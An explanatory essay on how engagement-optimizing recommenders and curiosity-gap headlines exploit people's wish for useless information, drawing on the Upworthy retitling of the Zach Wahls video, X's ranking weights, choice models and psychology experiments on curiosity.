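# How engagement optimization exploits human curiosity

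## Engagement metrics and what they are taken to show

Engagement optimization means selecting or producing content to increase engagement, which is the recorded use of a product and includes clicks, watch time, session length, likes and replies. Publishers, video sites and social media platforms all run systems that do this, called engagement optimizers, and some chatbot companies have the same incentive. People are often curious about things that will be of no use to them, and a few well-chosen words can create that curiosity. A system trained on clicks can learn to supply those words, and its operator may then count the clicks as evidence that people got something they valued.

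An early case from online publishing shows why that last step is doubtful. In January 2011 Zach Wahls, a 19-year-old student, told an Iowa House committee about growing up with two mothers as he argued against a proposed ban on same-sex marriage. A three-minute video of the speech appeared on YouTube as "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family", and Lambda Legal's *His Mothers' Son* (2011) put its audience at 2 million. At the end of November the progressive campaign group MoveOn.org posted the same video under a new title, "Two Lesbians Raised a Baby and This Is What They Got". Within a day it had more than 600,000 Facebook shares, likes and comments, according to The Advocate's *Instant Classic* (2011), and within days The Gazette (2011) reported nearly 13.5 million views.

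The story has since become attached to Upworthy, a site that Eli Pariser (formerly of MoveOn) and Peter Koechley started a few months later, and it has changed in the retelling. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) credits Upworthy's founders with the new title, gives its wording as "Had a Baby", and says it attracted 17 million views. In a talk reported in *How Upworthy Makes Important Content Sharable* (Stempeck, 2012), Koechley claimed 20 million additional views. But The Mother Company's *Zach Wahls, 19, Speaks to Iowa House Judiciary Committee* gives 17 million as the video's total after two years. If that is right, the second run brought in at most about 15 million.

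Nobody can say how many of those were due to the title. MoveOn had a large membership and put the video on its front page, and Wahls had appeared on national television since the first run. Angie Aker, the MoveOn editor who wrote the title, told The Advocate only that she had "a strong hunch" about its effect.

If the new title drew most of the extra clicks to the same video, though, it is unclear what those clicks show about what viewers wanted. In Stempeck's account, Koechley complained that nobody knew who the Zach in the old title was and that "family" might not interest them. The new title named the subject, so someone who cared about gay parents could now find a speech they would have valued all along, but it also withheld how the baby turned out. Laboratorium's *The Simple Distinction That Will Completely Change How You Think About Upworthy* (2013) treats these as separate acts. It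 argues that telling readers why they might care respects them, while hiding what the post contains takes away the information they need to decide whether it is worth their time. The Wahls title did both. Koechley added that it regularly outranked pornography in Google searches for "two lesbians", which suggests that the same click count also included people who had hoped for a different video.

### From candidate items to a ranked feed

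MoveOn's editors chose their title by hand, but most selection now happens in software. The best-documented example is X (formerly Twitter), which has published large parts of its recommendation code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version. When a user opens the main feed, the system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others found using models of the user's interests. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe. A model ranks the rest, and a final stage mixes the highest-ranked posts with advertisements.

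The ranking rests on predictions about behaviour. In the documentation that X (2026) published with a later version of its code, a neural network takes in what the user has liked, answered and shared, and then estimates for each candidate the probability of each of a list of actions. The list includes liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering on the post and following its author. It also includes blocking, muting and reporting. A weighted sum turns these probabilities into one score:

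score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the score's probabilities, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from its weights, which are the company's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. In 2023, X weighted a reply at 13.5, a repost at 1.0 and a like at 0.5. In August 2026, it published weights that cut the reply to 5.0.

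A hypothetical example shows how the weights affect ranking. Suppose the model predicts that 2% of users will reply to a post about a zoning dispute, 1% will repost it and 10% will like it. For a photograph of a puppy, it predicts 0.5%, 3% and 30%. Under the 2023 weights, the zoning post scores 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33 and the photograph scores about 0.25. If the reply weight drops to 5.0 and the other weights stay the same, the zoning post scores 0.16 and the photograph about 0.21, so the photograph ranks higher even though the users and predictions haven't changed.

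The platform logs what the user then does and uses the log as training data. YouTube has said publicly that its recommender learns every day from more than 80 billion signals. Each round of training uses behaviour that earlier rankings helped to produce, and the log contains no reactions to items that ranked too low for anyone to see.

Companies also change the system itself and use A/B tests to decide which changes to keep. An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions and compares what they do. If 100,000 people see each of two thumbnails, and 1,000 click the old one and 1,300 the new one, the clickthrough rate (the share of people shown a link who click it) has risen from 1.0% to 1.3%. Because users were assigned at random, a gap of that size almost certainly comes from the thumbnail. The Wahls comparison lacked this control. Upworthy later ran thousands of such tests on its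 headlines. A well-run test measures how a change affected the clickthrough rate or another metric, but not whether a higher number is good for the users.

The metrics companies choose make commercial sense. Session length, engagement and return visits measure attention, which platforms sell to advertisers, as the Knight First Amendment Institute observes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, think advertising is only part of the problem. They model a platform that aims only at its users' welfare and find that it can still go wrong, because it has little to go on except the same behavioural logs and must make assumptions about what they mean.

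### The revealed preference assumption

People who rely on engagement metrics usually assume that users' choices show what they want. Economists call this revealed preference, and the idea goes back at least to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. YouTube makes the same assumption when it explains why a click is a useful signal: "you wouldn't click on something you don't want to watch."

This assumption is attractive for good reasons. Behaviour is plentiful and takes almost no effort to record, whereas ratings take effort and most people don't leave them. *TrueLearn* (2019), a paper on recommending educational material, makes this point in favour of watch time. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues criticise the assumption in *Human bias in algorithm design*, but they concede that people often cannot explain their preferences and that behaviour can reveal preferences nobody knew about. For example,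 a tennis fan might never think to ask for jazz, but if other people who watch the same tennis videos also watch jazz, the system can offer some and record whether the fan watches it. The assumption also spares the company from deciding what is good for its users, which few users would want it to do.

YouTube found early on that clicks don't reliably show what viewers want. In its example, a viewer looking for footage of a Wimbledon match clicks on a promising thumbnail and gets a fan talking in a bedroom, then clicks on another and gets another fan. Each click looks like a success, even though the viewer hasn't found the match. In 2012 the company added watch time to its signals, reasoning that someone who spends 20 minutes on highlights and a few seconds on commentary wanted the highlights. Views immediately dropped by 20%, but YouTube kept the change. Watch time was probably a better measure,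 but using it still assumed that people's behaviour reveals what they want. YouTube later began surveying viewers as well, having noticed that people also stay up late watching videos they would rather not have watched.

The assumption holds up well in some settings. If thousands of students with an exam on Friday watch one tutorial on integration by parts to the end but leave its rivals after a minute, that tutorial is very likely the better one. The students came with a purpose of their own, and they can tell within minutes whether the explanation is helping by trying the next problem. They also lose nothing by leaving if it isn't.

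Education research offers some evidence for this. *TrueLearn* cites work that links watch time to better learning outcomes. *Predicting Engagement in Video Lectures* (2020) found that lectures with low ratings also had low engagement, while engagement with highly rated lectures varied a good deal. In that setting, watch time seems decent for finding bad lectures but much worse for ranking good ones. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues gives a reason to expect watch time to work well for students like these. If users stay only as long as their considered judgement favours staying, longer sessions generally mean happier users, but session length becomes a less reliable sign of happiness when impulse keeps some of them there.

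### Reading values off choices

To turn choices into values, a system needs a rule that connects the two. A strict rule would say that people always take the option worth most to them, but a single odd choice would refute it. Peysakhovich, in *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2*, describes the rational actor as the workhorse model for inferring goals from behaviour, in recommender systems among other places. In practice researchers often soften it into the Boltzmann choice model, in which better options are more likely choices but not certain ones:

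P(i) = exp(β × u_i) / Σ_j exp(β × u_j)

Here u_i is the value of option i to the chooser, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the options so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β (beta) measures how closely choice follows value. At β = 0, value has no influence and the person picks at random. As β grows, the person picks the best option more reliably.

Suppose the student has three videos to choose from: a clear tutorial worth 2 units to her, a muddled one worth 1, and a celebrity interview worth 0. At β = 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives the middle column below.

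| Video | Value | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear tutorial | 2 | 33.3% | 66.5% | 95.0% |
| Muddled tutorial | 1 | 33.3% | 24.5% | 4.7% |
| Celebrity interview | 0 | 33.3% | 9.0% | 0.2% |

A preference-learning system runs the calculation backwards, inferring the values from the percentages. The clear tutorial gets 66.5 choices for every 24.5 that go to the muddled one. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 1, which must equal β times the difference in value. If the analyst sets β to 1, the clear tutorial is worth one unit more, but setting β to 2 reduces the difference to half a unit. Choices alone determine only the product of β and the difference in value, so the analyst has to assume β or get it from another source. Chatbot developers use the two-option version of this formula, called Bradley–Terry, to train reward models on people's judgements of which of two answers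 is better.

The model treats a student's choice of the muddled tutorial or the interview as a mistake caused by decision noise, random variation that serves no purpose of the student's. The formula has no term for any other reason to choose them. If these mistakes really are random, this does little harm, because over thousands of choices the most valuable option is still the most popular, as long as β is above zero.

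A title that withholds the ending is different because it pushes nearly everyone it affects towards the click, and the formula would count that push as value. Given the clicks from both of its titles, the formula could assign the Wahls video two different values. People also cannot judge the quality of an article before they consume it, an old point from the economics of information that *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019) repeats. The student can at least stop watching once she sees that a tutorial is no help. Someone who clicks to learn what two lesbians got has to choose before knowing whether the answer is worth having, and may have wanted only to stop wondering. What happens to the inference from choice to value, and to the systems that rely on it, when people choose out of curiosity rather than for the value of what they will find?

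## Wanting information that has no use

The answer depends partly on whether people can use what they find out. Someone who tries an unfamiliar channel to see if it is worth following can use what they learn to decide what to watch next week. Most people who wondered what the two lesbians got had no decision that depended on it. Decision theory has a measure that distinguishes these cases.

### The value of information

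The value of information is the expected result of the best decision a person can make with the information, minus the expected result of the best decision they can make without it. If u(a, s) is how well option a turns out in state of the world s, then:

value of information = E[max_a u(a, s)] − max_a E[u(a, s)]

E is the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term, the person learns the state and then picks the best option, while in the second they have to pick before learning it.

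Suppose the student with the Friday exam has time for one more video. A familiar teacher's video will add 5 marks to her score. A new teacher's video will add either 9 marks or none, and she thinks these equally likely, so on average it adds 4.5. Without more information, she should watch the familiar teacher. But a classmate has seen the new video and knows whether it is good. If she asks him first, she can watch the new teacher when the video is good and the familiar one when it isn't, which gives her (9 + 5) / 2 = 7 marks on average, 2 more than if she hadn't asked.

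Now suppose the new video could add at most 4 marks. She would watch the familiar teacher whatever the classmate said, so the verdict is of no use in choosing, however much she would like to hear it.

If she asks in the first case because the answer could change her choice, she is doing instrumental exploration, which means seeking information because it can improve later decisions. Asking in the second case is non-instrumental information seeking, because the answer cannot improve any later decision. Experimenters can test for non-instrumental seeking by charging for the answer. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, give the example of a clairvoyant who charges $100 to reveal whether stock prices will rise. An investor who cares only about money should pay only if acting on the answer will bring in more than $100.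 Someone who understands that an answer is worth nothing by this measure and still pays for it must want it for some other reason.

### Telling exploration from noise

A student who picks the unknown teacher might be exploring, or she might have chosen carelessly. The Horizon task, an experiment that Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, helps to distinguish the two. Players choose between two slot machines whose payouts vary around different, unknown averages. In the version that *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes, a game lasts 5 or 10 plays and the experimenters dictate the first four, so the player has either one free choice or six. Only players with six can use what they learn from trying the less familiar machine, because players with one have no later choice to improve.

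*A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* explains how the dictated plays make it possible to measure two kinds of exploration. In some games, players see one machine pay out once and the other three times. If they choose the less familiar machine more often with six choices left than with one, the increase measures directed exploration, a deliberate search for information. In other games, they see each machine pay out twice, so they have equal information about both. If they choose the machine with the lower average more often with six choices left than with one, the increase measures random exploration.

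*Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* describes random exploration as extra noise in how people compare options, and reports that people seem to add more of it when it helps them. Occasionally picking the machine that looks worse is a decent way to find out if it is better. Because this variation has a purpose, it isn't decision noise as defined earlier. The mistakes people make with only one choice left are closer to that definition.

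The Horizon task reveals little about curiosity for useless information, though. A player who simply likes trying unfamiliar machines will presumably do so even on the last play, so comparing long and short games removes that liking along with the noise. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* describes this control for people's attraction to the unknown as an advantage of the method. To study that attraction directly, experimenters have to offer information when no later choice depends on it.

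### Paying to know sooner

In 2009, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka let monkeys choose between a cue that revealed whether a large or a small drink of water was coming and a cue that revealed nothing. The monkeys preferred the informative cue, even though their choice had no effect on the drink. *To know or not to know?*, a review of such experiments in animals, reports that dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to the value of information as they do to the value of food and water. It also reports that monkeys value information more when they are more uncertain and when it arrives earlier.

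Bennett and colleagues adapted the design for 40 staff and students at the University of Melbourne. On each trial a lottery paid 20 cents or nothing, with equal chances. While they waited for the result, participants watched five cards turn over, one every three seconds. They chose either a set in which mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards a loss, or a set whose colours were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, deducted from any winnings. The researchers told participants that the outcome was already fixed.

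Participants chose the informative cards on 44% of trials and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings to see them. Always choosing them would have cost about 11%. The information was free on a quarter of trials, so even if participants took every free offer, they must also have paid on about a quarter of the remaining trials. Their preference held steady over seven blocks of trials, so it is unlikely that they were paying to learn how the game worked. A second group of 40 behaved almost identically and slightly preferred cards that turned over faster.

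In later variations, participants also exerted physical effort and endured pain for this kind of information (summarized in *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress*). For example, in *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) offered to tell 40 people the result of a coin flip immediately if they would accept a painful stimulus. Much of this work comes from the same group of researchers using similar tasks, so it is better evidence that the effect is repeatable than that it applies widely.

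The prices may overstate how much people value information. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, people would pay an average of 1.06 cents for information about an uncertain outcome, but they would also pay 0.72 cents when the outcome was certain and there was nothing to learn. So perhaps two-thirds of the price had little to do with information. People may have liked the informative display for some other reason, or not thought hard about such small sums. The difference of about a third of a cent is the better estimate of what they would pay to resolve the uncertainty.

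### Finding out what might have been

In these lotteries the news was as likely to be good as bad, so participants may have been hoping to hear that they had won. *The Lure of Counterfactual Curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama, 2021) tested whether people would seek news that was almost certain to disappoint them. Participants chose how many times to pump up a cartoon balloon. Each pump added points, but if they passed a randomly chosen limit, the balloon burst and they lost the points. Players who stopped in time kept their points and could then see how much further they could have gone. Since very few stopped exactly at the limit, those who looked nearly always learned that they could have won more.

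Across five experiments with 30 people each, participants asked to see the limit after 46% of their successful rounds. On average, they felt worse after looking than after declining to look. The share who looked varied greatly with what they had to give up to do so. *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions* (Bogani, Tentori and colleagues, 2024) reports similar variation in a card game with 620 people, who drew a card from one of two decks and could then check what they would have drawn from the other.

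| Study | Price of looking | How often people looked |
|---|---|---|
| FitzGibbon and colleagues | Nothing | 67% |
| FitzGibbon and colleagues | 4 seconds of rapid key presses | 46% and 56% |
| FitzGibbon and colleagues | 5-second wait | 44% |
| FitzGibbon and colleagues | 5 points | 18% |
| FitzGibbon and colleagues | 30-second wait, offered once | 71% |
| Bogani and colleagues | Nothing | 50% and 51% |
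| Bogani and colleagues | 5 pence | 7% (younger adults) and 9% (older adults) |

Even tiny fees put most people off. A single pump of the balloon was worth about 50 points on average, ten times the fee for looking. In the card game, the researchers paid out only one randomly chosen round in 20, so a 5-pence fee cost the player a quarter of a penny on average. Even so, 62% of players never paid it. This is the main qualification to the headline findings. Interest in missed outcomes seems to be common but weak, at least when people have to pay to satisfy it. They were much more willing to spend a few seconds, and a click usually takes no more than that.

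The 30-second wait comes from a preregistered replication, for which the researchers fixed the hypotheses and design in advance. It addressed the objection that players in the first five experiments might have looked because they hoped to learn something useful for later rounds. They had 60 rounds, and they pumped about five times when six or seven would have earned the most. Simulations suggested that looking would barely help them, but they may not have known that. In the replication, the 216 people who banked money on a single final round had no later round to improve, and 153 of them still waited to see what they had missed. Their mood fell by 113 points on a 400-point scale, compared with 21 points for those who declined.

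That comparison alone doesn't prove that looking lowered people's mood, because they chose whether to look, and those already dwelling on the result may have been more likely to do so. But among people who looked, mood fell further the more money they had missed, while among those who declined, the amount made no difference. That pattern is hard to explain unless the information itself lowered their mood.

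The finding also held in a brain scanner. In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (Lau, Sakaki and colleagues, 2026), 38 people played the balloon game. They chose to see how much they had missed after 52% of successful rounds, and again felt worse for looking. After seeing that they had missed a lot, they pumped more on the next round, so some of them may have thought they were learning, even though the next limit was random.

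### Risking a shock

In *The Pandora Effect*, Hsee and Ruan (2016) left students alone with pens supposedly from another experiment, some of which gave an electric shock when clicked. According to Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good*, 27 students knew which pens gave shocks and another 27 knew only that some did. Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* reports that the students who did not know which pens gave shocks clicked 42% of them, compared with 14% for those who knew. The researchers found the same pattern with the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard and with pictures of repulsive insects.

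Both groups had pens to play with and spare time, so boredom alone can't explain the difference. Suspicion might explain some of it. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* reports that many people who gave themselves shocks while left alone to think said afterwards that they were curious about the shocks or did not trust the set-up. A student clicking an unmarked pen may have wanted to know whether the story about the pens was true, which is still curiosity, though not quite the kind Hsee and Ruan had in mind.

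Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* reports that people who acted on the uncertainty felt worse overall than people who had none to resolve. In a further experiment, participants who first had to predict how they would feel about their choice clicked fewer pens and felt happier, according to Medical Xpress (2016). This may be the most important result, because some of the students seem not to have considered whether knowing was worth the shock. If they had decided that it was, a moment's reflection should not have changed their minds.

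Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, compared curiosity with hunger. They showed videos of magic tricks and pictures of food to 32 people who had eaten nothing for at least two hours. After each video or picture, participants rated how much they wanted to know the secret or eat the food. They then saw a wheel of fortune showing their chance of losing, which ranged from one in six to five in six, and decided whether to gamble. If they won, they might get the secret or the food, and if they lost, they might get an electric shock at the end of the session.

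People accepted more gambles when they were more curious, just as they did when they wanted the food more, and the relationship was about equally strong for both. Curiosity didn't seem to work by making them optimistic, since people in a follow-up experiment who were more curious about a trick did not rate their chances of winning any higher. The researchers had set the shock at an uncomfortable but not painful level, and in the end they gave nobody a shock, though most participants in the later experiments said they had expected one. The study shows that more curious people take more risk for an answer, but unlike Hsee and Ruan, the researchers did not create the curiosity by hiding something from one group and not another.

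### Why people want useless answers

The best-known explanation comes from Loewenstein's *The psychology of curiosity* (1994). He thought earlier theories had failed to explain why curiosity is intense, passes quickly, goes with impulsive behaviour, and tends to disappoint people once they satisfy it. He proposed that curiosity is a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. They seek the missing information to end the feeling, much as a hungry person seeks food.

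The comparison helps explain the four features. A feeling of deprivation can be strong and push people to act before they think. It fades if something else takes their attention, because they feel the gap only while thinking about it. If the answer's main benefit is to end the discomfort, there may be little to enjoy afterwards. The theory also implies that people must know something about a subject to notice what they are missing, so curiosity should be greatest at moderate levels of knowledge.

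Golman and Loewenstein later turned the idea into a formal theory in *Information gaps* (2018). In a stripped-down form, the discomfort of an open question is:

discomfort = w × H

H is the person's uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy, and w is how much attention they pay to the question. A question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit. If one of them has a 90% chance of being right, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. Learning the answer reduces the entropy to zero and removes the discomfort. The full theory also includes how pleasant or unpleasant the answer is to think about, which *The demand for and avoidance of information* uses to explain why people sometimes avoid news, such as news about questions they would rather not dwell on.

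Suppose a reader has never wondered whether a certain actor has fallen out with his brother. The reader's uncertainty is at its maximum, but attention (w) is 0, so the discomfort is also 0. If a headline raises the question and w goes from 0 to 2, the reader has 2 units of discomfort and a reason to click, even though the answer is no more useful or interesting than before.

The balloon experiment in the scanner gives mixed support to the formula. Players who banked after two or three pumps were much less certain of the limit than players who banked after nine or ten, but they were no more likely to look, which doesn't fit the part of the theory about uncertainty. Players did look more often when each pump was worth more points. That fits the part about attention, on the plausible assumption that people attend more to high stakes.

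*The value of what's to come* offers another explanation, that people want advance information because good news lets them savour a reward while they wait. This could explain much of what happened in the lotteries, where a player who saw mostly black cards could enjoy the win a few seconds early. It doesn't explain the balloon game, where players had already banked their points and could expect only disappointment.

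Another possible explanation is that people get satisfaction from learning progress, meaning an improvement in their ability to predict the world. That would explain why a child loses interest in puzzles she has mastered and in puzzles she can't make progress on. But knowing the result of one fair lottery doesn't help anyone predict the next, so a strict version of this account can't explain why people would pay to know it. Bennett and colleagues suggest a looser version. Outside the laboratory, people can rarely calculate what information will be worth, and a general taste for it may lead them to things that turn out to be useful. If so, the participants were following a generally useful habit in an experiment designed so that the information couldn't help them.

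Several psychologists think the word "curiosity" covers more than one state. Dan, Leshkowitz and Hassin (2020) distinguish an urge to know from interest. Noordewier (2020) separates a wish to end the discomfort of not knowing from a wish to discover something new, and argues that the balance between them determines whether curiosity feels good or bad. Shin and Kim (2019), in *Homo Curious*, reserve the word for an appetite that one specific piece of information can satisfy, and distinguish it from interest. Readers may click on the same link because they have an urge to know how a story ends, which learning the ending satisfies, or because they are interested in the subject and may want another book about it.

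### Wanting to know and liking the answer

People can strongly want something that gives them little pleasure. Neuroscientists call the pull of a reward, or of a cue that promises one, "wanting" or incentive salience, and distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure the reward gives. Walking past a bakery can make someone want a pastry they won't particularly enjoy. In the magic-trick study, the striatum, a brain region involved in reward, was more active when participants accepted a gamble, whether for a secret or for food. Lau and colleagues say this supports the idea that a teasing question acts on people as the smell of food does.

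In Loewenstein's account, people act to escape an unpleasant state, but on the incentive-salience view, the answer can attract them even if they don't feel bad. People's choices cannot easily show which view is right. Bennett and colleagues found that a penalty for uncertainty explained their data well, but they point out that a bonus for information would predict exactly the same choices. The brain scans don't settle the question either, because the striatum does many other things and participants in the magic-trick study were not asked how their curiosity felt.

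The experiments show that wanting to know something is a poor guide to how people will feel once they know it. But an unhappy discovery isn't always a case of wanting without liking. Someone who learns that a friend has died will be miserable and still be glad to have been told. The balloon players may also have been glad to know what winnings they had missed, since the researchers asked how they felt but not whether they wished they hadn't looked. The finding that students clicked fewer pens after imagining the result is better evidence of a conflict between an urge and a considered preference.

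### Hard cases

Medical tests show that the definitions can be hard to apply. A biopsy result is useful when a surgeon needs it to decide whether to operate. A test for an untreatable disease can't help a patient choose a treatment, but the patient may also be deciding whether to have children, retire early or warn a sister who could carry the same gene. If the result could change any of those decisions, wanting it is instrumental. Information can look useless because the person judging it has overlooked some of the decisions it could affect.

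Suppose instead that the patient has settled all of that and can hear the result either tonight or tomorrow morning. Nothing they could do overnight depends on it, so wanting to hear tonight is non-instrumental. Few people would call it foolish, since a night without wondering may be worth a good deal. It seems better not to count that relief as a use, and to say that information can be useless for decisions and still worth having. Almost any answer relieves the person who was wondering about it, so counting relief would make nearly all curiosity instrumental and the distinction pointless.

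People can also be wrong about what is useful. A balloon player who studies the random limits to improve her next bet believes she is exploring, although she can't learn anything about the next balloon from them. By the definition used here, she is seeking non-instrumental information, but her motive is practical. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that some of their players may have made this mistake. About a quarter of players checked the other deck in every round when it was free, and only 1% did so when it cost 5 pence. A clearer explanation of the odds might deter a confused player, but it wouldn't deter one who can't bear not to look.

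Online, the answer to a question usually comes with something to watch or read, so the same click can be instrumental or non-instrumental. Clicking on the Wahls video is instrumental for a father who hopes it will help him talk to his gay son that evening, and non-instrumental for a viewer who is only curious about the title.

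## Headlines that withhold information

Most people who became curious about the Wahls video had not been wondering about it before they saw the headline. MoveOn's editor made them curious by writing that two lesbians had raised a baby and leaving out how he turned out. Publishers call this a curiosity gap headline, after the gap people feel between what they know and what they want to know. It is one kind of clickbait, a headline or thumbnail designed to get clicks by withholding or overstating what the content delivers. The more traditional summary headline states the article's main point.

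The term "curiosity gap" comes from psychology, but here it describes a style of headline writing. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias point out that publishers use this style without knowing what any particular reader already knows. Publishers hope that enough people will notice when a headline leaves something out and be bothered by it.

Complaints about clickbait often fail to distinguish withholding information from exaggeration and deception. *Click me…! The influence of clickbait on user engagement in social media* (Jung, Stieglitz and colleagues, 2022) quotes an example from a reputable newspaper, a Washington Post headline saying that doctors had traced a woman's stomach pains to "something she swallowed" a decade earlier. The headline withholds what the object was. If the article names it, the headline has not misled readers, though the answer may not have been worth a click.

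A headline can exaggerate without withholding information. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* gives the example "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer." Someone who reads only that headline comes away believing in the link, probably too strongly.

A deceptive headline leads the reader to expect something the article doesn't contain. Wasike (2026) separates deceptive from non-deceptive clickbait by whether the headline matches the story, and gives the paper's own title, *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, as an example of the deceptive kind, since the paper reveals no hidden secrets. Another of Wasike's examples advertises the "tragic" life story of Tom Hanks but leads to a rambling article about unsuccessful projects and family problems. A headline can deceive and withhold information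 at the same time, but it can also withhold a great deal while being accurate.

### Ways of leaving something out

The most common device is forward reference. Words like "this" and "he" usually refer to something already mentioned. In "this one trick", "this" refers to something the headline hasn't mentioned, so the reader has to open the article to find out what it is. Wasike repeats an example collected by the linguists Blom and Hansen, which describes Kim Jong-Un, without naming him, as a man who "loves Beatles, menthol cigs" and wants muscles like Van Damme's.

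A writer can get a similar effect by describing the subject without naming it, as Wasike does with "college professor", or by asking a question that the article answers. Emotional words such as "shocking" suggest that the missing fact is worth knowing, though they don't withhold anything themselves.

Suppose a local paper runs the summary headline "Council to close Elm Street library in June to save £200,000". An editor who wanted more clicks could rewrite it in several ways.

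| Technique | Rewritten headline | Position of a reader who doesn't click |
|---|---|---|
| Forward reference | This Is What the Council Will Close in June | Doesn't know what is closing |
| Unnamed subject | A Much-Loved Local Building Has Weeks Left | Doesn't know which building, or what will happen to it |
| Question | Is Your Library About to Close? | Doesn't know whether their library is affected |
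| Exaggeration | Council Declares War on Reading | Thinks the council is hostile to libraries |
| Deception | Every Library in Town to Close in June | Believes something false |

People who use the Elm Street library learn what they need from the summary headline, and people who use another library can skip the article. With the question headline, both groups have to click to find out which library it is. Many of those clicks would be instrumental in the sense of the last section, because a parent who takes a child to story time every Tuesday does need to know. But the parent needs to click only because the editor left out a fact that would have fitted in the headline. The paper would record more engagement even if no reader ended up better informed.

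The style has spread beyond sites like Upworthy. The Max Planck Society's *Journalism* describes research that compared news headlines with Upworthy's and with the titles of scientific preprints. Over time, the news headlines became more like clickbait on most of the variables the researchers considered.

### How much to leave out

An editor who withholds information from a headline has to decide how much to withhold. Loewenstein's information-gap theory suggests leaving a moderate gap in readers' knowledge. Kang and colleagues tested the idea in 2009 with 40 trivia questions, including what instrument was invented to sound like a human singing (their answer was the violin). According to *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information*, participants silently guessed each answer, then rated their curiosity from 1 to 7 and then their confidence in the guess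 from 0 to 100%.

Curiosity was low when people had no idea of the answer and when they felt sure of it, and it peaked when their confidence was between about 45% and 55%. Kang and colleagues also found that people were more willing to spend time or tokens on the answers they were more curious about, so their ratings matched their behavior.

The formula from the last section, in which discomfort is attention times uncertainty, easily explains why curiosity falls as people become sure of an answer. It explains less easily why curiosity is also low when people have no idea. Someone with no idea which instrument it was is more uncertain than someone hesitating between the violin and the cello, so their attention must be low enough to outweigh the extra uncertainty. This is plausible, since a question that brings nothing to mind is easy to forget, but it is an extra assumption.

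Several groups have replicated the inverted U, though it doesn't appear in every study. *The limits of curiosity?* cites a trivia study by Wade and Kidd in which people were more curious when they thought they were right, perhaps because they wanted confirmation. Dubey and Griffiths argue that the shape depends on which answers people expect to use. In their experiments, curiosity peaked at moderate confidence when the subjects people felt confident about were the most likely to come up again. When every subject was equally likely to come up, people were most curious about the ones they knew least.

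Confidence ratings measure only indirectly how large a knowledge gap someone perceives. In two preregistered experiments reported in *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, Frede, Bardach and colleagues (2026) showed some participants directly how much they knew. About 500 people in each experiment took a test on elephant conservation in Botswana, with three questions on each of six subtopics. They then chose whether to read or skip a short chapter on each subtopic. Before each choice, half of them saw a bar showing how much they knew about that subtopic, based on their test score (0%, 33%, 67% or 100%). The others saw only the topic. In the second experiment, everyone also knew that they would retake the test afterwards.

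Each ratio in the table is the odds of reading a chapter for people who saw the bar, divided by the odds for people with the same score who didn't see it. If half of the people without the bar read a chapter, a ratio of 3.18 would mean that 76% of those with the bar did, and a ratio of 0.23 would mean that 19% did.

| Score on the subtopic | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.35 | 2.50 (not significant) |
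| 33% | 3.18 | 8.33 |
| 67% | 1.19 (not significant) | 3.67 |
| 100% | 0.23 | 0.21 |

In both experiments, people read more when they learned that they knew a third of the material, and much less when they learned that they knew it all. The evidence for the left side of the inverted U is weaker. Among people who saw the bar, reading peaked at 33% in the second experiment, but in the first, reading was about as common at 0% as at 33%. Fewer than 50 people in each experiment scored zero on any subtopic, so neither result deserves much weight.

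As they had planned, the researchers left out everyone who read all six chapters or skipped all six, which removed more than half of each sample. In the first experiment, 40% of those who saw no bar read all six, compared with 30% of those who saw it. In the second, the shares were 51% and 35%. So besides making people want to read more, the bar helped them see which chapters they could skip, as a good summary headline does. A curiosity gap headline doesn't help readers in this way, and its writer has no commercial reason to do so.

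### The Upworthy archive

Experiments on real and mock headlines have produced conflicting results on whether withholding information works. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine results from five earlier studies. Curiosity headlines did significantly worse than summary headlines in three of these results, did significantly better in two, and showed no clear difference in four. Seven of the nine came from laboratories, where researchers mostly asked people what they would read or watched them choose from a list. Some of the effects were tiny. In the largest study, with 2,057 people, question headlines lowered the stated intention to read by 0.03 on a five-point scale.

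Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected that the studies disagreed because they sorted headlines into only two types. If clicks rise and then fall as headlines withhold more information, leaving out a detail should increase clicks on a headline that reveals too much and reduce them on one that already reveals too little. Two experiments could then test the same omission and get opposite results because they started from different headlines.

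Checking this required many experiments, which Upworthy had already run. The Upworthy Research Archive contains the site's headline tests from January 2013 to April 2015, when it was at its most popular and reached about 50 million people a month. Editors usually wrote four or five combinations of headline and image for an article, and software showed these at random to visitors in a sidebar next to whatever they were reading. In the part of the archive that the researchers used for their pilot, the average clickthrough rate was 1.33%.

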